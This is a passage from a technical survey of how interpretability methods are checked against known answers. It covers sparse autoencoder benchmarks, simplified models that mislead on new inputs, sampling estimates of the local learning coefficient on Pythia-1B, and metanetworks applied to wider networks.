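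Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, also supplied the correct numbers but made the problem harder by using 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time. They tested four sparse autoencoder designs. TopK keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each activation, while BatchTopK fixes only the average number across a batch. JumpReLU learns a threshold for activating features, and Matryoshka trains smaller parts of its dictionary to reconstruct the activation alone.

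When all features were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them. The other designs recovered almost none, although they explained about 67% of the variation in the activations. BatchTopK matched only 3 of the 3,200 features at a cosine similarity above 0.8. Korznikov and colleagues then made a few features common and most of them rare, as in practice. All four designs now explained about 71% of the variation, but TopK recovered 43% of the features and the others 7 to 9%, almost all of them among the most common.

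*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) adds more of the structure expected in language. It has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Some features tend to occur together, and 10,880 of them form trees in which a specific feature can be active only if its parent is, as "golden retriever" implies "dog". The autoencoders have room for only 4,096 features. The best design, Matryoshka, reached an F1 of about 0.88. Simple classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the activations contained enough information to do better. Matching pursuit, which picks features one after another, reconstructed the activations best but recovered the features poorly. More overlap between the feature directions improved its reconstruction and worsened its recovery.

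Rankings can depend on the details of the test even when the answers are known. Korznikov and colleagues ran their four designs on the same benchmark, and Matryoshka came last in recovery. It had beaten two of the other designs, BatchTopK and JumpReLU, in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's experiments. The two groups used different training settings and different formulas for matching directions.

These experiments also indicate how much each simplifying assumption matters:

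| Assumption in simple tests | Language models | Effect of dropping it in synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Features are equally common | A few are common and most are rare | TopK recovery falls from 99.9% to 43% |
| Features are independent | Related concepts occur together | Reconstruction usually improves, detection gets slightly worse |
| The number of features is known | Unknown, and probably larger than the dictionary | Learned features tend to mix several true ones |
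| The number active at once is known | Unknown | A setting that is too high catches more occurrences but adds false ones |
| Every feature is a single direction | Some seem to be circular | Not tested in these benchmarks |

### The same methods on language models

Nobody has a list of a language model's true features, so researchers use indirect scores. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained autoencoders with up to 34 million features on the commercial model Claude 3 Sonnet. They found features that respond to a concept across languages and in images, such as one for the Golden Gate Bridge, and showed that changing a feature's strength can change the model's behaviour to match. They acknowledged that they had no gold standard for judging a whole set of learned features. About 65% of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample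 of ten million tokens.

Korznikov and colleagues tested the usual scores using baseline autoencoders that stay partly random. One has fixed random directions, and another has a fixed random encoder, the part that determines when each feature is active. In a third, training can adjust the directions, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on a middle layer of the language model Gemma-2-2B. Classification measures how well a single feature identifies a property of the text, where 0.5 is chance. Editing measures whether swapping features changes one fact about a subject without changing others.

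| Score | Fully trained | Directions near random start | Random directions | Random encoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.57 | 0.48 |
| Classification | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| Editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.55 | 0.64 |

A language model's short descriptions of the features were also almost as accurate for the version with directions near their random starting values (0.88) as for the fully trained version (0.90).

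Korznikov and colleagues overstate their result when they describe the restricted versions as matching the trained autoencoders. The best-performing version is also the least random. They calculate that a true feature would almost never fall within a random direction's permitted range by chance, but a direction can still turn partly toward a feature. In a space with 2,304 dimensions, it can keep a similarity of 0.8 with its starting point and reach about 0.6 with a feature perpendicular to that starting point. With completely fixed directions, the editing score falls from 0.72 to 0.55. Across three model layers and two designs, the trained autoencoders were significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for classification and 20 of 30 for editing. Training clearly adds something, but a classification score of 0.72 is weak evidence that the autoencoders found the model's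 features when random directions give 0.69.

TopK's advantage in the synthetic test did not appear on Gemma either, where its restricted versions again came close to the trained one. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the advantage was an artefact of the simple setup. Another possible explanation is that TopK does recover more of Gemma's features than other designs, but the available scores don't reflect it.

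Researchers can use synthetic data to test the scores themselves. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, computed three scores from SAEBench, the standard benchmark for autoencoders trained on language models, on 35 autoencoders whose true recovery was known. Classification from a few features was the most reliable. Its rank correlation with true recovery was between 0.48 and 0.87 for tasks involving features the autoencoders could be expected to learn. Targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether deleting features damages one classifier and spares others, had a correlation with recovery of −0.03 at its usual setting. Spurious correlation removal, which measures how much deleting features reduces a classifier's bias, ranked a perfect autoencoder below 11 of the 35 trained ones. When it deleted 500 features instead of 10, its correlation with recovery was −0.64.

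On Gemma-2-2B, with 500 features deleted, both of these unreliable scores fell during training, as if training made an autoencoder worse. Chanin also compared four similar autoencoders, training each three times. Only seven of 34 scores reliably distinguished the four autoencoders, and four of those seven measure reconstruction. When a design improvement is small, its benchmark result may therefore depend mostly on the random seed.

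Chanin also summarises three negative results from 2025 on practical tasks. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple classifiers on the raw activations outperformed classifiers on autoencoder features when data were scarce, labels were noisy or the inputs had shifted. Wu and colleagues found that prompting, or adding the difference between two average activations, steered a model better than autoencoder features did. A Google DeepMind team found similar weaknesses on a safety-relevant classification task and lowered the priority of its autoencoder research. In all of these tasks the researchers had already chosen the concept, and for such tasks a simple classifier is now the baseline to beat. The results are less informative about whether autoencoders can discover concepts nobody had thought to look for.

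### Simplified models that fail on new inputs

A known-answer test can also mislead if its inputs are too similar to those used to build the estimator. *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues, 2023) gave an early demonstration of this with small transformers trained to close brackets. The training sequences had 20 types of bracket, nested at most ten deep. The researchers simplified the attention head in the second layer. They could run the original model on every input, so they measured the simplification's error directly by comparing the two models' predictions.

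One simplification reduced the numbers that determine where the head attends to four dimensions. The simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original on bracket patterns seen in training, but often disagreed with it on new patterns, where the original was still almost perfect. Anyone studying only the simplified model would have underestimated how well the original generalises.

Another simplification made the head attend only to its highest-scoring position. It matched the original on new patterns but not on sequences nested more deeply than in training. On those sequences the original was about 75% accurate and the simplified model was slightly better, so it would have led to the opposite mistake of overestimating the original's accuracy. This simplification used no training data, so building an estimator without data does not protect it from distribution shift. Friedman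 and colleagues found similar gaps in larger models trained to predict Java code and tested on other programming languages.

### Whether results on built networks carry over

Gupta and colleagues regard their benchmark as a worst-case test, since a method that can't find the circuit in a small network that performs one task won't find it in a leading language model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso make the same argument about autoencoders. Every feature in their data is a direction, which is what autoencoders are designed for, so a design that fails there is unlikely to work on a language model. On this view, these tests can rule a method out, but a method that passes still needs harder tests. Lindner and colleagues likewise call evaluations on compiled models a minimum bar.

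The argument assumes that the built case is easier than the real one in every respect that matters, which is not always true. The very small gradients in InterpBench are one counterexample, and the overlap between features is another. In *SynthSAEBench*, a feature's cosine similarity with its closest neighbour averages about 0.15, roughly what Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect from a billion features in a model the size of Gemma-2-2B. The same calculation gives more than 0.35 for the 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions that Korznikov and colleagues used. A design that fails their much more crowded test might still work on a language model.

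A method's failure is more convincing when another method succeeds on the same data. TopK recovered 99.9% of the equally common features in the crowded test, so crowding alone can't explain why the other designs found almost none. The labelled classifiers provide the same kind of comparison in *SynthSAEBench*.

Built networks may be too clean for either result to carry over. Compiled models lack superposition, and an InterpBench model performs only one task. Letting a network learn more freely makes it more realistic, but its builders are then less certain that it learned the intended mechanism. Still, rejecting all such tests would leave many methods with no exact check. It is better to build a suspected difference into the test and see whether the result changes. When Chanin varied the synthetic data within reasonable limits, the correlation between spurious correlation removal and true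 recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Nobody knows which variant is closest to a language model, so a high correlation on one of them is no reason to trust the spurious correlation removal score.

The company with the password monitor could test its predictor of circuit size this way. Redundancy should be its main worry, since the ten-head toy models had room for only one route. It could train larger toy models to follow prescribed circuits with one, two or five independent routes, and check whether the predictor's error grows with the number of routes. If the error grows, the predictor is unsuitable for a frontier model that may have many routes. If the error stays small, redundancy is less likely to cause errors on the frontier model, but differences that nobody thought to build into the toy models still could.

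## The local learning coefficient, from linear networks to a billion parameters

The *local learning coefficient*, which can be computed exactly for deep linear networks, measures how tightly the training data constrain a network's weights. Many changes to a large network's weights barely affect its predictions, so the network has fewer effective dimensions than weights. Researchers now estimate the coefficient repeatedly during the training of models with billions of weights, hoping that changes in it show when a model learns something new.

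### How fast the low-loss region shrinks

The loss *L*(*w*) is the error of a network with weights *w*. Training ends at some weights *w*₀, which the theory assumes to be a minimum. Let *V*(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss is less than ε above the minimum. As the tolerance ε shrinks towards zero, this volume usually follows a power law,

*V*(ε) ≈ *c* ε^λ,

and the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient.

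With a single weight *u* and the loss *u*², the loss is below ε when *u* is between −√ε and √ε. This interval has length 2ε^(1/2), so λ = 1/2. With the loss *u*⁴, the length is 2ε^(1/4), so λ = 1/4.

| Loss | Length at ε = 0.01 | Length at ε = 0.0001 | Shrinks by a factor of | λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² | 0.20 | 0.02 | 10 | 1/2 |
| *u*⁴ | 0.63 | 0.20 | 3.2 | 1/4 |

The loss *u*⁴ is flatter near its minimum than *u*², so more settings of *u* keep the loss low and the coefficient λ is lower. A weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing to λ. If the loss is a sum of squares of *d* separate weights, λ is *d*/2, the highest possible value. λ is lower when weights can compensate for one another. For example, the loss (*u* + *v*)² has two weights, but λ is only 1/2 because the low-loss region is a strip whose width shrinks like √ε.

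At some minima, the power law has an extra factor, a power of −log ε. The definition also requires choosing a radius for "nearby", as *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes, and this choice causes problems later.

*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) describes the coefficient as the number of extra bits needed to specify the low-loss region when the loss tolerance is halved. In Bayesian statistics, it determines how fast the prediction error falls as the dataset grows. Calculating it exactly for an arbitrary network requires resolution of singularities, an algebraic procedure that is intractable in general.

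### From volume to a sampling estimate

*The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) introduced the local version of the coefficient and a way to estimate it without computing the volume. The estimator samples weight settings near the trained ones, favouring those with low loss, and averages their loss.

To see why an average loss reveals an exponent, write *K*(*w*) = *L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*₀) for the excess loss, and give each setting a probability proportional to exp(−*tK*(*w*)) for some positive number *t*. If *V*(ε) = *c*ε^λ, the volume of settings with an excess loss close to ε is proportional to ε^(λ−1). The average excess loss is therefore

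E[*K*] = ∫ ε^λ e^(−*t*ε) dε / ∫ ε^(λ−1) e^(−*t*ε) dε = λ/*t*,

with both integrals running from zero to infinity. Multiplying the average by *t* gives λ. For the loss *u*², the samples follow a normal distribution with variance 1/(2*t*), and *t* times this variance is 1/2, as it should be.

*Temperature.* The number *t* is the inverse temperature, a term from physics. A high *t* keeps the samples close to the minimum, where the power law holds. But researchers can measure the loss only on *n* examples, and at a very high *t* the result depends heavily on the quirks of those examples. A theorem by the mathematician Sumio Watanabe supports the compromise *t* = *n*β with β = 1/log *n*. With this choice the estimator

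λ̂ = *n*β (E[*L*ₙ(*w*)] − *L*ₙ(*w*₀))

has no systematic error in the limit of large *n*, under certain technical conditions. Here *L*ₙ is the average loss on the *n* examples. With a million examples, *n*β is about 72,000, so an average excess loss of 0.001 gives an estimate of 72.

*Localization.* To stop the samples from wandering off to other minima, the estimator also multiplies the probability by exp(−γ‖*w* − *w*₀‖²/2), which penalises distance from the trained weights. Without any influence from the loss, each weight would then vary with a standard deviation of 1/√γ. The penalty also changes the estimate. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ in some direction, that direction should contribute 1/2, but it contributes

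½ · *t*μ / (*t*μ + γ).

With *t*μ = 9, the contribution is 0.45 for γ = 1 and 0.04 for γ = 100. A strong penalty therefore masks the curvature being measured, but a penalty that is too weak lets the samples leave the neighbourhood.

*Langevin sampling.* A large network has too many weight settings to draw samples directly, so the estimator takes a random walk:

1. Start at the trained weights.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss on a small random batch of examples and multiply it by *n*β.
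3. Add the localizing pull, γ(*w* − *w*₀), and move against the sum, scaled by half the step size η.
4. Add random noise with variance η to every weight.
5. Repeat, discard an initial stretch of the walk, and average the loss over the rest.

As a formula, each step changes the weights by

Δ*w* = −(η/2)[*n*β∇*L*(*w*) + γ(*w* − *w*₀)] + √η ξ,

where ξ is standard normal noise. This method is stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, or SGLD, and one such walk is a chain. *Preconditioned* versions give every weight its own step size. RMSProp preconditioning, borrowed from an optimiser of that name, takes smaller steps for weights whose recent gradients were large.

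Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, show that the usual proofs of convergence for SGLD do not apply here. These proofs assume a limit on how fast the gradient grows away from the minimum, and even a two-layer linear network exceeds it. Whether SGLD gives the right answer must therefore be tested empirically.

### Tests on networks with a known coefficient

A deep linear network multiplies its input by several matrices in turn, with no nonlinear step between them. It can compute only what a single matrix could, but many different weight settings give the same product. If ten 100-by-100 matrices multiply to an invertible matrix, the network has 100,000 weights, but the loss constrains only the 10,000 entries of the product, so λ is 5,000 instead of 50,000. If the product is not invertible, the calculation is harder, and a formula Miki Aoyagi published in 2024 gives the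 lowest coefficient among all the optimal weight settings.

The first evidence of accuracy came from models with two weights. Furman and Lau tested larger models. On a ReLU network with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, SGLD agreed almost exactly with a slower sampler that uses the whole dataset at every step. On deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights, the estimates closely matched the theoretical values.

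Lau and colleagues tested linear networks by generating weights at random and comparing the estimate with Aoyagi's minimum. Hitchcock and Hoogland point out that this minimum is only a lower bound on the coefficient at those weights. They instead constructed weight settings whose own coefficient they could calculate. "Special" settings have the lowest coefficient for the task and are the most degenerate, meaning their loss is flat in the most ways. "Generic" settings are usually less degenerate, and calculating their coefficient requires solving a series of integer optimisation problems, which was feasible only up to about 10,000 weights.

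They compared five samplers on special settings in networks of about 100,000 to 100 million weights. They ran each chain for 50,000 steps with a million examples and γ = 1, and discarded the first 90% of the steps. Every sampler had an average error near zero at some step size, but for plain SGLD, many chains broke down numerically at those step sizes. SGLD with RMSProp preconditioning and a similar version based on the optimiser Adam were accurate over a wider range of step sizes and varied less. In the larger networks, these two samplers also put pairs of networks in the right order more reliably.

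The authors recommend RMSProp partly because its failures are easy to notice. When the step size is too large, its estimates jump far above *d*/2 or become invalid numbers, while the Adam version's estimates deteriorate gradually, with little warning. The authors saw the same advantage in a small language model with four attention layers, where RMSProp gave consistent estimates across training and plain SGLD could return plausible but inaccurate ones. They had no exact values for that model, though, so they could compare only the stability of the estimates.

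The recommendation has limits. On the small networks with generic settings, both preconditioned samplers systematically overestimated the coefficient, and the authors have no explanation. Plain SGLD was accurate there but underestimated the coefficient at special settings. Nobody knows which pattern would appear at generic settings in a network with 100 million weights, because the exact values cannot be computed at that size.

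Linear networks are also an incomplete test of degeneracy. Their coefficient always equals half the number of independent constraints that define the set of optimal weights nearby, but in general half that number is only an upper bound. For example, the loss *u*⁴ has one constraint, *u* = 0, but its coefficient is 1/4, not 1/2. A sampler could therefore pass every test on linear networks without being tested on a minimum of this kind.

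The estimator has also been tested on nonlinear networks trained on modular addition. For networks with roughly 500 to 8,000 neurons, the estimates grew almost linearly with the modulus, as theory predicts, but were about twice the theoretical value for the simplest solution. This may be because the trained networks contained at least four copies of the adding circuit. For networks that had memorised a random table, the estimates grew roughly with the square of the table's width, so their growth rate correctly distinguished memorisation from learning to add.

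### Chains that left the neighbourhood in Pythia-1B

*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, November 2026) applies the estimator to Pythia-1B, an open language model with a billion weights and 154 checkpoints saved during training. The model's task was to close nested brackets of several types. Nobody knows the model's exact coefficient, so Ji, Wang and Sun checked whether the sampler stayed in the neighbourhood that the definition requires.

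They defined this neighbourhood by the model's predictions. The old and new predictions may diverge by at most 0.02 nats on average (a nat is a unit of information based on the natural logarithm). The loss may change by at most 0.1 nats and the accuracy by at most two percentage points. No weight matrix may move by more than half its typical weight, measured as the root mean square of its entries.

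The test covered five components and the whole model at four checkpoints, which makes 24 conditions with two chains each. It used the reference software's standard settings, including γ = 100, with four combinations of two temperatures and two step sizes. With each combination, all 48 chains ended outside the neighbourhood. The median displacement was 3.0 times the typical weight for the smaller step size and 6.9 times for the larger.

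The estimate was negative in 21 to 24 of the 24 conditions, depending on the settings. A true coefficient can't be negative, because the low-loss region does not grow when the tolerance shrinks. The formula gives a negative number when the sampled weights have a lower average loss than the starting point, as happens if the trained weights are not a minimum for the task. Pythia-1B was trained to continue ordinary text, so a few steps on bracket examples can lower its loss on brackets. At the final checkpoint, the loss of the whole model fell from 1.38 to 0.81 nats in one setting.

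For example, suppose a model has one weight *u* and loss ½(*u* − 0.1)², but the chain is centred on *u* = 0, with *n*β = γ = 100. The samples then have mean 0.05 and variance 0.005, so their average loss is ½(0.005 + 0.0025) = 0.00375. The loss at the centre is 0.005, so the estimate is 100 × (0.00375 − 0.005) = −0.125, although the correct coefficient is 1/2.

The noise alone explains most of the displacement. In a separate set of measurements across the whole of training, the authors used 160 steps of size 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ for each attention head. Each step adds noise with a standard deviation of √(2.5 × 10⁻⁵) = 0.005 to every weight. Independent steps add up in variance, so after 160 of them the standard deviation is

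√(160 × 2.5 × 10⁻⁵) = √0.004 ≈ 0.063.

Over all components and checkpoints, the median predicted displacement was 2.6 times the typical weight in Pythia-1B, which implies a typical weight of about 0.024. The localizing pull was far too weak to matter during such a short run.

Stronger localization solves this problem but makes the samples depend less on the loss. To keep the displacement at 5% of a typical weight, 1/√γ must be about 0.0012, which makes γ about 700,000. By the formula for a quadratic loss at the standard temperature, a direction then needs a curvature of about 1,100 to contribute even a quarter to the estimate. Ji and colleagues found that with such strong localization, the gradient of the loss had a negligible effect on the chain. All 48 chains stayed inside the neighbourhood, but they were sampling little more than the normal distribution imposed by the penalty (the prior).

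This result doesn't show that every sampler would fail, because Ji and colleagues tested only plain SGLD. They report no run with RMSProp preconditioning, the version that did best on large linear networks. Preconditioning might help by reducing the noise on sensitive weights, but it also increases the noise on weights with small gradients, so it could move many weights even further. The chains were also short, at 160 steps compared with 50,000 in the linear benchmark. Longer chains would still move weights too far, since γ = 100 eventually allows a standard deviation of 0.1, about four times the size of a typical weight, in any direction where the loss is flat.

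A large displacement does not always ruin an estimate. The linear benchmark used an even weaker setting, γ = 1, and still recovered many coefficients accurately. In linear networks, the weights can move along long flat valleys without changing the output. On Pythia-1B, however, the predictions changed by a median of 1.6 to 3.5 nats depending on the settings, far above the limit of 0.02.

### A measurement restricted to small changes

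Ji and colleagues therefore vary one attention head or MLP layer at a time, scaling the changes to the typical weight of each matrix. They also replace the loss with the divergence from the model's original predictions. The trained weights minimize this divergence exactly, so the estimate cannot be negative. For measurements across training, they draw random changes and discard any that leave the neighbourhood. When the changes are 2.5% of the typical weight, nearly every draw stays inside.

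At the final checkpoint, they used changes of about 10% and a Metropolis sampler, which accepts or rejects each proposed move so as to preserve the intended distribution. They ranked all 144 components by this estimate and by the effect of *zero-ablation*, which is how much the predictions change when a component's output is set to zero. On synthetic bracket strings, the rank correlation was 0.64 across all components, 0.51 among the 128 heads, and 0.80 among the 16 MLP layers.

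On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, and among the heads it was slightly negative. The natural sample had only 177 scored positions, compared with 5,493 in the synthetic one. Perturbing every weight by the same absolute amount instead of the same percentage raised the correlations to 0.86 on synthetic strings and 0.56 on natural text. No theory determines whether absolute or percentage perturbations are right, so neither pair of numbers is the definitive measure of agreement between the two methods.

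The local learning coefficient and the effect of ablation can differ even when both are exact, so agreement between them would not prove the estimate accurate. Suppose a model's output is normally distributed with variance 1 and mean *s*θ, where the trained weight θ is 1. The coefficient is 1/2 for every positive *s*, but setting θ to zero has an effect of *s*²/2, which can be very small or very large. Comparing the estimate with ablation tests whether it helps find important components, and on the synthetic task it helps moderately.

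The restricted estimate is also not really the learning coefficient. It ranks the components almost exactly as the total curvature of the loss does, with a correlation of 0.997. For a quadratic loss with curvatures μ₁, μ₂ and so on, the estimate is

½ Σ *s*μᵢ / (1 + *s*μᵢ), where *s* = *t* × (size of the changes)².

For three directions with curvatures 1, 0.01 and 0.0001, the exact coefficient is 1.5, since all three are constrained. The formula gives 0.50 for *s* = 10, 1.00 for *s* = 1,000 and 1.45 for *s* = 100,000. As *s* increases, the estimate includes weaker constraints, and it levels off only after it includes them all.

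In Pythia-1B the estimate does not level off. Ji and colleagues computed its quadratic part for all components and found that it grew about fourfold for every tenfold increase in *s* between 10⁴ and 10⁶, and faster after that. The model has no clear gap between constrained and free directions, so the estimate depends mainly on where the researcher sets the cutoff between them. At the setting used for the comparison with ablation, *s* = 10, doubling the size of the changes nearly quadrupled the estimate but barely changed the ranking of a test panel.

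### Whether a miscalibrated estimate can track training

An estimate does not need the right absolute value to track change or rank components. Ji and colleagues provide some of the best evidence that even chains far outside the neighbourhood can be informative. They made nearly 50,000 SGLD estimates across training, at a very low inverse temperature, and compared them with a linear probe for the distance to the last unmatched opening bracket. The model learns this distance gradually, and an estimate might be expected to detect the stage at which it does so.

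The median correlation between a component's estimates and the probe's score was 0.75 across checkpoints. Much of this could arise simply because both quantities rise with time, but the correlation was still 0.60 after a steady time trend was removed. For the effect of ablating the component, the correlation was 0.15, and it fell to 0.02 after the same adjustment. Changing which steps were averaged nearly doubled the typical estimate but barely changed the ranking of the components (a correlation of 0.99).

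Two further results weaken the case. Between neighbouring checkpoints, changes in the estimate were almost unrelated to changes in the probe's score, with a correlation of about 0.05. The estimates followed the slow course of learning but could not show when a particular step happened. For the model as a whole, they also had a correlation of about −0.99 with the ordinary loss. The perturbed model was so badly damaged that its loss was 9 to 10 nats whichever checkpoint the chain started from. The estimate was therefore close to a constant minus the original loss, and plotting the loss would have given most of the curve. The estimates for single components do contain information beyond loss and weight size, since their correlation with the probe's score is still 0.46 after controlling for both.

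The loss curve and the size of the weights are therefore a fair baseline for a claimed training stage. An estimate that adds nothing to these two may still change at the right moment, but they would detect the change with less computation.

Ji and colleagues cite 2026 studies that applied the coefficient and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion weights and to a 9-billion-weight reward model, which scores other models' answers. They argue that work at this scale has had no independently identified mechanism to compare with and no standard for how far the chains may move. Useful results on these models would be evidence that the methods work as practical tools, but they would not show that the estimate is the exponent in the volume law.

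### Diagnostics for a sampling run

Each failure on Pythia-1B suggests a check that needs no exact value. Ji and colleagues used the thresholds below for displacement, predictions and chain agreement. These thresholds are reasonable starting points, but other tasks may need different ones.

| Check | What to compute | Sign of trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Distance moved, relative to the typical weight in each matrix | Above 0.5 |
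| Predictions | Divergence between the original and perturbed predictions | Above 0.02 nats |
| Sign and range | The estimate itself | Below 0 or above *d*/2 |
| Gradient against noise | Size of the loss-gradient term divided by the noise, and a second run without the gradient | Nearly the same result without the gradient |
| Agreement of chains | Variation between chains compared with variation within them | R̂ of 1.01 or more, or fewer than 400 effective samples |

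Users can predict the displacement before they run anything. In a direction where the loss is flat, its standard deviation after *S* steps is at most the smaller of √(η*S*) and 1/√γ. If this bound is larger than a typical weight, the settings are unsuitable for a local measurement unless the loss itself keeps the weights near their starting values. It is best to check each matrix separately, because an average over the whole model can hide one matrix that moves far.

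A change in *predictions* is more directly relevant, since weights can sometimes move far along a valley without affecting the predictions. In the measurements across training, the average loss of the perturbed whole model at the final checkpoint was 10.6 nats, close to the 10.8 that uniform guessing among the model's 50,304 tokens would give. The chain therefore can't have been measuring the region around the trained model.

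The easiest check is the sign of the estimate. A negative estimate usually means that the starting point is not a minimum of the loss on these examples, or that the chain has begun to train the model. Replacing the loss with the divergence from the model's own predictions prevents negative estimates, but a positive sign then no longer counts as evidence. The upper limit, half the number of weights, is a weak check for large components. An attention head in Pythia-1B has about 2.1 million weights, so the limit rules out only estimates above about a million.

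The *gradient-to-noise ratio* shows whether the loss influences the walk at all. For a single step, it is

(η/2) *n*β‖∇*L*‖ / √(η*d*).

In the measurements across training, the median gradient-to-noise ratio was about 0.00001, and under the standard settings the ratio reached at most 0.004. A run can still work with a low ratio, because the gradient can push in the same direction for thousands of steps while the noise partly cancels, but a short run will be mostly noise. Repeating the run with the same random numbers but no gradient shows more clearly how much the gradient matters. For the whole model, removing the gradient raised the average loss from 10.6 to 11.6 nats. The gradient therefore had some effect, but noise caused most of the increase from the original 1.4 nats. Reducing the step size to limit the displacement lowers the ratio further, and users may need many more steps to compensate.

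*Agreement across chains* helps show whether a run has been long enough. The statistic R̂ is close to 1 when separate chains cover the same range of values, and the effective sample size adjusts the sample count for similarity between successive samples. Ji and colleagues required four chains for their restricted measurements. In 90% of the earlier SGLD runs, the average loss was still rising from the first half of the retained samples to the second, so those chains had not settled. Agreement is necessary but weak evidence, since chains also agree when very strong localization makes them all reflect the prior.

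A run that passes all five checks can still return an estimate that depends on its settings. Users can test for this by halving and doubling both the temperature and the radius. If the estimate stays the same, it may be close to the true coefficient. If it changes but the ranking of components or checkpoints does not, users can report the ranking and should state the settings with every value. They can also run the same sampler on a deep linear network of similar size, where the exact coefficient is known, and compare the estimate with it.

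## Predictors trained on small networks and applied to larger ones

Estimating the local learning coefficient takes thousands of sampling steps for every network. A learned predictor lets researchers do most of this sampling on small networks. Researchers call a predictor a *metanetwork* if it is a neural network that takes another network's weights as its input data. Most deep learning research instead treats weights as the end product of training (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *A Survey of Weight Space Learning*).

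Predictors trained on small networks can be very accurate on similar networks. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) cites work from 2020 that predicted the accuracy of small networks from statistics of their weights with an R² of at least 0.98. Whether a predictor still works on larger networks depends on its design and on how those networks were trained.

### Equal answers for equivalent networks

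Ma, Dayan and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable Graph Metanetworks*, trained metanetworks on networks of one width and tested them on wider ones, where the width is the number of neurons in a layer. Their metanetworks treat a network as a graph, with neurons as points and weights as lines between them. The metanetwork keeps a short list of numbers *h*ᵢ for every neuron *i* and repeatedly updates it from the neurons that feed into it:

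*h*ᵢ ← ψ(*h*ᵢ, Σⱼ φ(*w*ᵢⱼ, *h*ⱼ)),

where *w*ᵢⱼ is the weight from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, and φ and ψ are small learned functions. It then pools the lists of all neurons into one prediction. Because φ and ψ are the same for every neuron, the metanetwork can read a network of any width, but nothing in this basic design makes its answers right at widths it has not seen.

Networks of different widths can compute the same function. Suppose a hidden neuron feeds the output through a weight of 6. Two copies that receive the same inputs can replace it without changing the output if their output weights add up to 6, such as 3 and 3 or 5 and 1. If a property depends only on the function, a metanetwork should return the same value for all three networks.

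The table shows what three designs compute from the output weights. In the first two, φ squares the weight, as a simple example of a learned function.

| Output weights | Basic design: sum of squares | Rescale, square and average | Matrix product: plain sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 36 | 36 | 6 |
| 3 and 3 | 18 | 36 | 6 |
| 5 and 1 | 26 | 52 | 6 |

The basic design gives different answers for the original neuron, two equal copies and two unequal copies. Ma and colleagues multiply each weight by the number of neurons in the layer it comes from, then average the messages instead of adding them. They also average over each layer in the final pooling. The two equal copies then have rescaled weights of 6 and 6, so the average of their squares is 36, the same as for the original neuron. The unequal copies have rescaled weights of 10 and 2, so their average is still different, at 52.

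The *matrix-product* design fixes this by replacing φ with plain multiplication. It combines weights the same way the network does, so weights of 5 and 1 are equivalent to a single weight of 6. This works for every way of dividing the weight if messages travel only from input to output. A version that also sends messages backward handles only some of the divisions.

### Similar answers for similar networks

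Separately trained networks are almost never exact copies of each other, so a metanetwork also has to be *continuous*, meaning that its output should change only slightly when the network's function changes slightly. Suppose a layer connects 1,024 neurons to 1,024 others, and every weight is either 1/1,024 or −1/1,024. If the signs follow a suitable pattern, most contributions cancel, and the layer shrinks any vector of activations to 1/32 of its length. Wider layers of this kind bring the activations even closer to zero, but their rescaled weights are still all 1 or −1. A metanetwork that transforms each weight separately can therefore produce very different outputs for this layer and a layer of zeros, although the two layers do nearly the same thing. In the matrix-product design, the contributions also cancel inside the metanetwork.

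### Why the training rule matters

Even a well-designed predictor can fail on wide networks if they end up with a different kind of weights from narrow ones. Whether this happens depends on the *parameterization*, the rule for adjusting the initial weights and learning rates to the width. Ma and colleagues compared the default parameterization in the software library PyTorch with the maximal-update parameterization, or μP.

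Under μP, the hidden neurons in a network with one hidden layer behave throughout training roughly like independent draws from a distribution that is the same at every width. A wider network has more draws, so the averages that the metanetwork computes converge as the width grows. Under the default rule, the size of the weights, measured on the scale that matters for the function, grows with the square root of the width. At 42 times the width, it is about 6.5 times as large even at initialization, so the metanetwork receives weights unlike any in its training data.

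Both rules have a free constant, which Ma and colleagues set so that the rules agree at the training width. The metanetworks therefore trained on the same distribution of networks under both rules, and only the wider test networks differed.

They also prove that, under μP, the matrix-product design's error on wider networks approaches its error at the training width as the training width grows. The proof covers plain multilayer networks with a fixed number of layers, trained with the same optimiser on the same data for the same number of steps. It also requires assumptions about the property, the simplest being that the metanetwork can represent it exactly. The result is a limit, so it does not bound the error of a metanetwork trained at width 24.

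### Results up to 42 times the training width

In one set of tests, each small network stores one image by returning the brightness at any position, and the metanetwork identifies the digit or item of clothing in the image from the weights alone. For digits, Ma and colleagues trained the metanetwork on 51,000 networks of width 24 and tested it at widths up to 1,024, or 42.7 times the training width. In another set, the metanetwork predicts the accuracy of image classifiers. They trained it on 8,000 classifiers with 16 channels per layer (the counterpart of width) and tested it on classifiers with up to 512.

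On all four datasets, the changes for equal copies improved the results on wider networks, and the matrix-product design improved them further. Every design did much better on networks trained with μP, but only the matrix-product design on μP networks kept nearly the same score at every width. With the default rule, the widest networks also stored their images less accurately, which may explain part, but not all, of the decline.

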